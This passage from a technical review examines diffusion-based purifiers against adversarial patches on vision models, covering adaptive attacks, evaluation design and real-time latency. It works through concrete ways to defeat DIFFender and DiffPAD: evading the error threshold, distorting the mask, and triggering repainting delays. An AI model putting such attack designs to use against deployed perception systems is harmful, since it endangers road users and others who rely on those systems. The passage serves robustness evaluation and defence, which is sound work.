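Long denoising chains and random repainting, which defenders cite as obstacles to attack, are part of the restoration step. A patch attacker usually has more to gain from attacking the localization step, because if the defence doesn't find the patch, it doesn't repaint it, and the downstream model receives the patch in full.

In DIFFender, localization is also the cheaper step to attack. It uses six one-step estimates, so an attacker can differentiate through six runs of the network instead of a whole denoising chain. A dedicated attack would look for the patch that maximises

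L(f(x_adv)) − λ · D(x_adv)

where L is the classifier's loss on the unrepaired image, D is the average disagreement between the estimates inside the patch, and λ sets the balance. If D falls below DIFFender's threshold everywhere, the repainting step doesn't matter. The attack still has to average over random noise, but each sample costs little.

A patch that gets past the purifier may be less able to fool the target model. The benchmark's dog patches give a rough idea of this trade-off, since they got past DIFFender but were weak. But they weren't optimised against DIFFender, and a patch that was wouldn't need to look like a dog. It would only need to be something that the diffusion model restores the same way each time.

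DiffPAD's more exposed weak point is its rule that an image with a mean squared restoration error below 62 is clean. Suppose the scene contributes an error of 30 per pixel. A patch covering 5% of the image can then have an error of (62 − 0.95 × 30) / 0.05 = 670 per pixel, or about 26 brightness levels out of 255, before the image reaches the threshold. A patch covering 1% can have an error of about 57 levels. Coarse, smooth patterns survive shrinking and restoring far better than fine noise, so an attacker would penalise the restoration error, which would favour patches made of large, smooth shapes. Zheng and colleagues' success against LGS shows that smooth patches can still fool a detector. An identity attack does not reveal this weakness because its gradient ignores the restoration error.

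An attacker can also design a patch that makes the defence mask the wrong area. If one quarter of a patch were noisy and the rest smooth, DiffPAD would count only the noisy pixels and draw a window with a quarter of the patch's area, leaving the other three quarters in the image. A patch could also make the defence mask too much. For example, a patch beside a pedestrian could spread the mask onto the person, and the repair would then paint over them, as the attacker intended.

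An attack on restoration works only if the mask misses part of the patch or is distorted, because otherwise the fill doesn't depend on the attacker's pixels. Such attacks mainly threaten defences that rebuild the masked region, where a missed strip of patch can influence the whole fill. Räber and colleagues describe a whole-image version, which ignores the classifier and searches for the input that the compression model reproduces worst.

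### What a convincing evaluation would include

A good test of a repair defence has to give the attacker every reasonable chance to succeed. The failures and disagreements above suggest these elements:

1. **A calibration run.** The evaluators first attack a defence that others have already broken, such as LGS. If accuracy stays near 50%, the attack needs work before anyone uses it on a new defence.
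2. **Separate attacks on each step.** One attack tries to hide the patch from localization, one tries to leak pixels or distort the mask, and one goes through the whole pipeline. An image counts as robust only if it survives all of them.
3. **Gradients suited to each step.** Localization in DIFFender is short enough for exact gradients, apart from the threshold, where the evaluators try both a sigmoid and an identity. For the repainting step they use a short deterministic sampler in place of the identity.
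4. **Attacks that need no gradients.** Patches optimised on another defence, or found by random search, can reveal gradient masking. If they do better than the gradient attack, the gradients were misleading.
5. **Curves instead of single numbers.** Accuracy should level off as the number of steps and the number of averaged runs grow. If it is still falling at 100 steps, the test stopped too early.
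6. **A free choice of patch.** The attacker chooses the position as well as the pixels, and can make the patch faint, smooth or partly blank. Random placement measures average harm, while the definition by Chiang and colleagues asks for the worst case.
7. **Repeated runs on the finished patch.** A randomised defence may repair the same image correctly on one run and fail on the next. If a patch gets through on 10% of independent runs, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 is 88%.
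8. **Equal treatment of rivals.** Every defence faces an attack tailored to it, on the same images and classifiers and with a similar budget, and the evaluators report its accuracy under attackers who ignore it as well.

This test takes less compute than it might seem, because it doesn't need many images. An attack with 100 steps, averaging 20 purifier runs at each step, needs about a million runs for 512 images but only 200,000 for 100 images. With 100 images, an accuracy near 88% has a standard error of about three points, which is too large to separate DIFFender from SAC but small enough to detect a collapse like the one Chiang and colleagues found, from 71% to 3%.

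## Is the repair fast enough for live perception?

A purifier works on every image before the downstream model processes it, so its running time delays every later step. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a new image every 33 ms. If the detector takes 15 ms of that, the purifier has 18 ms left.

None of the nine empirical defences that Zheng and colleagues timed runs within 33 ms per image, even without a detector. The table gives their approximate time per image, the number of frames skipped for each frame repaired, and the number of repairs finished in five seconds. Five seconds is roughly how long a patched road sign might stay in view of a car at 50 km/h, which covers about 70 metres in that time.

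| Defence | Time per image, ms | Frames missed per repair | Repairs in 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 44 | 0.3 | 113 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 62 | 0.9 | 80 |
| NutNet | 71 | 1.1 | 70 |
| Zmask | 417 | 12 | 11 |
| NAPGuard | 459 | 13 | 10 |
| LGS | 832 | 24 | 6 |
| Jedi | 3,419 | 102 | 1 |
| DIFFender | 12,240 | 366 | 0 |
| PAD | about 30,000 | about 900 | 0 |

A faster chip or a smaller input image could bring SAC and NutNet within the time limit. DIFFender would not finish its first frame before the car passed the sign. Slower defences weren't reliably more accurate, since NutNet had the best average score in the benchmark and DIFFender the worst.

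Running purifiers in parallel would increase the number of frames repaired per second but not shorten the delay for each frame. With 368 copies of DIFFender, each working on a different frame, the system would keep up with the camera, but each repaired image would still be 12 seconds old. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 170 metres in that time.

### Why published times disagree

Fu and colleagues also timed several defences, and their results differ sharply from the benchmark's. The times below are in seconds per image.

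| Defence | Fu and colleagues, 256 × 256 pixels | Zheng and colleagues, 416 × 416 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.27 | 0.044 |
| Jedi | 0.32 | 3.42 |
| DiffPAD | 2.45 | – |
| DiffPure | 8.59 | – |
| DIFFender | – | 12.24 |

The benchmark's images have 2.6 times as many pixels as the other study's, so both SAC and Jedi should take longer on them. Jedi took 11 times as long, but SAC took only a sixth as long. Jedi is therefore 78 times slower than SAC in the benchmark and barely slower in the other study.

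Hardware and code probably account for much of this. The images may matter too. Jedi's classical inpainting fills each hole pixel by pixel from the edge inward, and the benchmark's hiding attacks put a patch on every person in the scene, so scenes with more people take more work to repair.

The 832 ms for LGS also seems to come from how the code is written. On a 416 × 416 image, the method does simple arithmetic on about 1,700 overlapping blocks, which a graphics processor should finish in a few milliseconds if it processes them in parallel. Rewriting the code would probably make LGS fast enough, though it wouldn't help against attackers who know about the defence.

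A rewrite would help the diffusion defences much less, because most of their time goes into running a large neural network repeatedly. DIFFender's figure is less certain than the others, since Zheng and colleagues timed a version they had partly rebuilt.

### Where the time goes in a diffusion repair

The running time of a diffusion defence is roughly

time ≈ passes per image × steps per pass × time per network evaluation

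DiffPAD runs two passes of 20 steps, which makes 40 evaluations in 2.45 seconds, or about 61 ms each if the rest of the method takes no time. At that speed, a single evaluation lasts almost two frames. Fu and colleagues ran their experiments on Nvidia A100s, which are data-centre processors, and a car's computer would usually be slower.

The DiffPure timing gives a rough check on this estimate. DiffPure usually adds and removes noise over at most 15% of the diffusion steps, or 150 network evaluations for a model with 1,000 steps. Dividing 8.59 seconds by 150 gives 57 ms per evaluation, close to the DiffPAD figure. Both methods seem to spend almost all their time running the network.

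Fu and colleagues count at least four passes in DIFFender, but the three that find the patch take only six evaluations in total. The repainting takes one evaluation for each step of a full chain. With 50 steps, a common choice for Stable Diffusion, DIFFender would need at least 56 evaluations, compared with DiffPAD's 40. With 20 steps it would need 26, fewer than DiffPAD.

Parallel computing can shorten the search but does little to speed up the repainting. The search's six estimates don't depend on one another, so a processor with enough memory can compute them together in little more time than one. The steps of a repainting chain must run in order because each starts from the previous step's result.

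### Repainting only when there is an alarm

Wei and colleagues suggest that DIFFender repaint an image only after an alarm, in which case most images need only the search. DIFFender would then need 6 evaluations on an image without an alarm and 56 on one with an alarm, compared with 150 for DiffPure. These counts make it plausible that DIFFender is several times more efficient than DiffPure, as Wei and colleagues say.

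If a is the share of images that raise an alarm, the average time per image is

average time = search time + a × repainting time

The benchmark gives only DIFFender's total time. If the version tested there used 56 evaluations of equal length, the search took about 1.3 seconds and the repainting about 10.9. DiffPAD could save time in the same way, since it already treats an image with a small restoration error as clean. Each of its two passes takes about 1.2 seconds.

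| Share of images with an alarm | DIFFender, average time | DiffPAD, average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 s | 1.2 s |
| 1% | 1.4 s | 1.2 s |
| 10% | 2.4 s | 1.3 s |
| 50% | 6.8 s | 1.8 s |
| 100% | 12.2 s | 2.5 s |

Skipping the repainting makes DIFFender about nine times faster when alarms are rare. But its search alone still takes as long as 39 frames, so neither defence becomes fast enough for video. At DiffPAD's speed of 61 ms per evaluation, the six estimates in DIFFender's search would take 0.37 seconds, or 11 frames, unless the processor computed them together.

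False alarms would also limit the saving. If a camera sees a patch in one frame out of a thousand, nearly every alarm comes from a clean image, so the alarm rate a is almost equal to the false-alarm rate. That rate seems high for DIFFender. When its developers blanked the masked pixels instead of repainting them, Inception-v3 mislabelled 13.7% of the clean images it had previously classified correctly (70 out of 512). The search must have marked something in at least those images. With an alarm rate of 13.7%, the average time in the example is 2.8 seconds. Ignoring very small masks might reduce this time, at the risk of letting small patches through.

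The average is also the wrong figure for a system that has to react to danger, because a patch that stays in view raises an alarm in every frame and the defence runs at its slowest throughout the attack. For a car this lasts a few seconds, but a poster opposite a fixed security camera could keep the defence at 12.2 seconds per image for as long as the poster stays up.

An attacker could also target the delay itself. A pattern that reliably triggers the search would hold the system up by setting off the repainting, even if it didn't fool the detector. Such a pattern should be easy to make, since ordinary noisy patches already trigger most of these searches. The safety case for a live system therefore has to use the processing time when the search raises an alarm, which is 2.45 seconds for DiffPAD on fast hardware.

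To avoid the delay, a system can blank the region as soon as the search marks it and repaint it later, if at all. Blanking takes almost no time, and in the tests that compared the two fills, it was only a few points less accurate than repainting. With a fixed camera and a motionless patch, the operator could also reuse one mask for many frames and run the search only occasionally. A patch on a walking person would move out of the mask, so the system would have to rerun the search or use another program to track the patch.

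### Fewer steps

The simplest way to speed up a diffusion repair is to take fewer steps. Ma and colleagues found that DisPatch protected detectors as well with 5 steps as with 50, so some detection tasks may need only a tenth of the steps for the same protection. Five evaluations at 61 ms each would take about 0.3 seconds.

Filling in the patch in one step is harder than finding it in one step, because a blurry fill loses much of the advantage that inpainting has over a plain colour.

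Even one step per pass would be too slow with the network DiffPAD uses. One evaluation for the search and one for the fill would take about 122 ms, or nearly four frames. To finish both in 33 ms, each evaluation would have to take less than 17 ms, and that would leave no time for the detector. Live repainting therefore needs a smaller or faster network as well as a shorter chain.

### Distilled purifiers

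Distillation trains a model to do in one or a few steps what the original diffusion model does in many. Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah (2025) applied it to purification in *DBLP* and reported taking about 0.2 seconds per image. Their method, Diffusion Bridge Distillation for Purification, builds on consistency models.

A diffusion model can follow a deterministic path from a noisy image x_t back to a clean one. A consistency model f learns to jump to the end of that path from any point on it, so it has to satisfy

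f(x_t, t) = f(x_s, s) for any two noise levels t and s on the same path

The consistency model learns to output the particular image at the end of the path, so one evaluation can produce a fairly sharp result, whereas the plain one-step estimate blurs many possible images together.

Huang and colleagues changed the training so that the path also removes the attack. An ordinary path from an attacked image would end at the attacked image. They add an adversarial perturbation ε_a to the training image, then adjust the noisy version at each step t so that it contains ε_a with the weight

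w_t = ᾱ_T · (1 − ᾱ_t) / (√ᾱ_t · (1 − ᾱ_T))

where T is the noisiest step and ᾱ_t measures, as before, how much of the picture survives at step t. Suppose ᾱ_T = 0.25. At step T the weight is 0.5, which is the same as the picture's own weight, so the starting point looks just like a real attacked image with noise added. At an intermediate step with ᾱ_t = 0.64 the weight has fallen to 0.15, while the picture's weight is 0.8. At step 0 it is zero. The model thus learns to start from an attacked image and finish at a clean one, and it doesn't need to know ε_a when it runs.

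The method also extracts edge maps from the image at several scales and uses them to guide the purification, so that it keeps detail a short diffusion chain would lose. Training takes relatively little compute because it adjusts only a small set of weights added to the diffusion model.

Huang and colleagues' purifier is faster than DiffPure and was also more accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. They report 94.8% clean accuracy and 60.7% robust accuracy, averaged over three types of attack, compared with 92.5% and 49.1% for DiffPure.

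These results are for perturbations with a limit on their total size, and patches are not subject to that limit. Like DiffPure, the method processes the whole image, and DiffPure failed against patches when the attacker knew about the defence. The edge maps could make the method less effective, because a patch has strong edges that the guidance would tend to preserve. Huang and colleagues' training scheme could in principle use patches as the perturbation ε_a, but the model would then have to generate the hidden content, not just clean it.

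Distillation looks more promising as part of a defence that already has a mask. If a distilled model replaced both of DiffPAD's chains and took 0.2 seconds for each, the repair would take about 0.4 seconds, a sixth of the current time. That would suit a face-recognition gate, which can wait for one good picture per person. It would still lag a live camera by 12 frames, and by more on the weaker processors in cars and drones. For cars and drones, a network such as NutNet's, with about 5,000 parameters, is a more realistic starting point.

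A shorter chain also makes the purifier easier to attack, because an attacker can differentiate through all its steps with little compute. Robustness measured on a slow purifier may therefore not carry over to its distilled version, so an operator would need to repeat the adaptive tests on the fast model.
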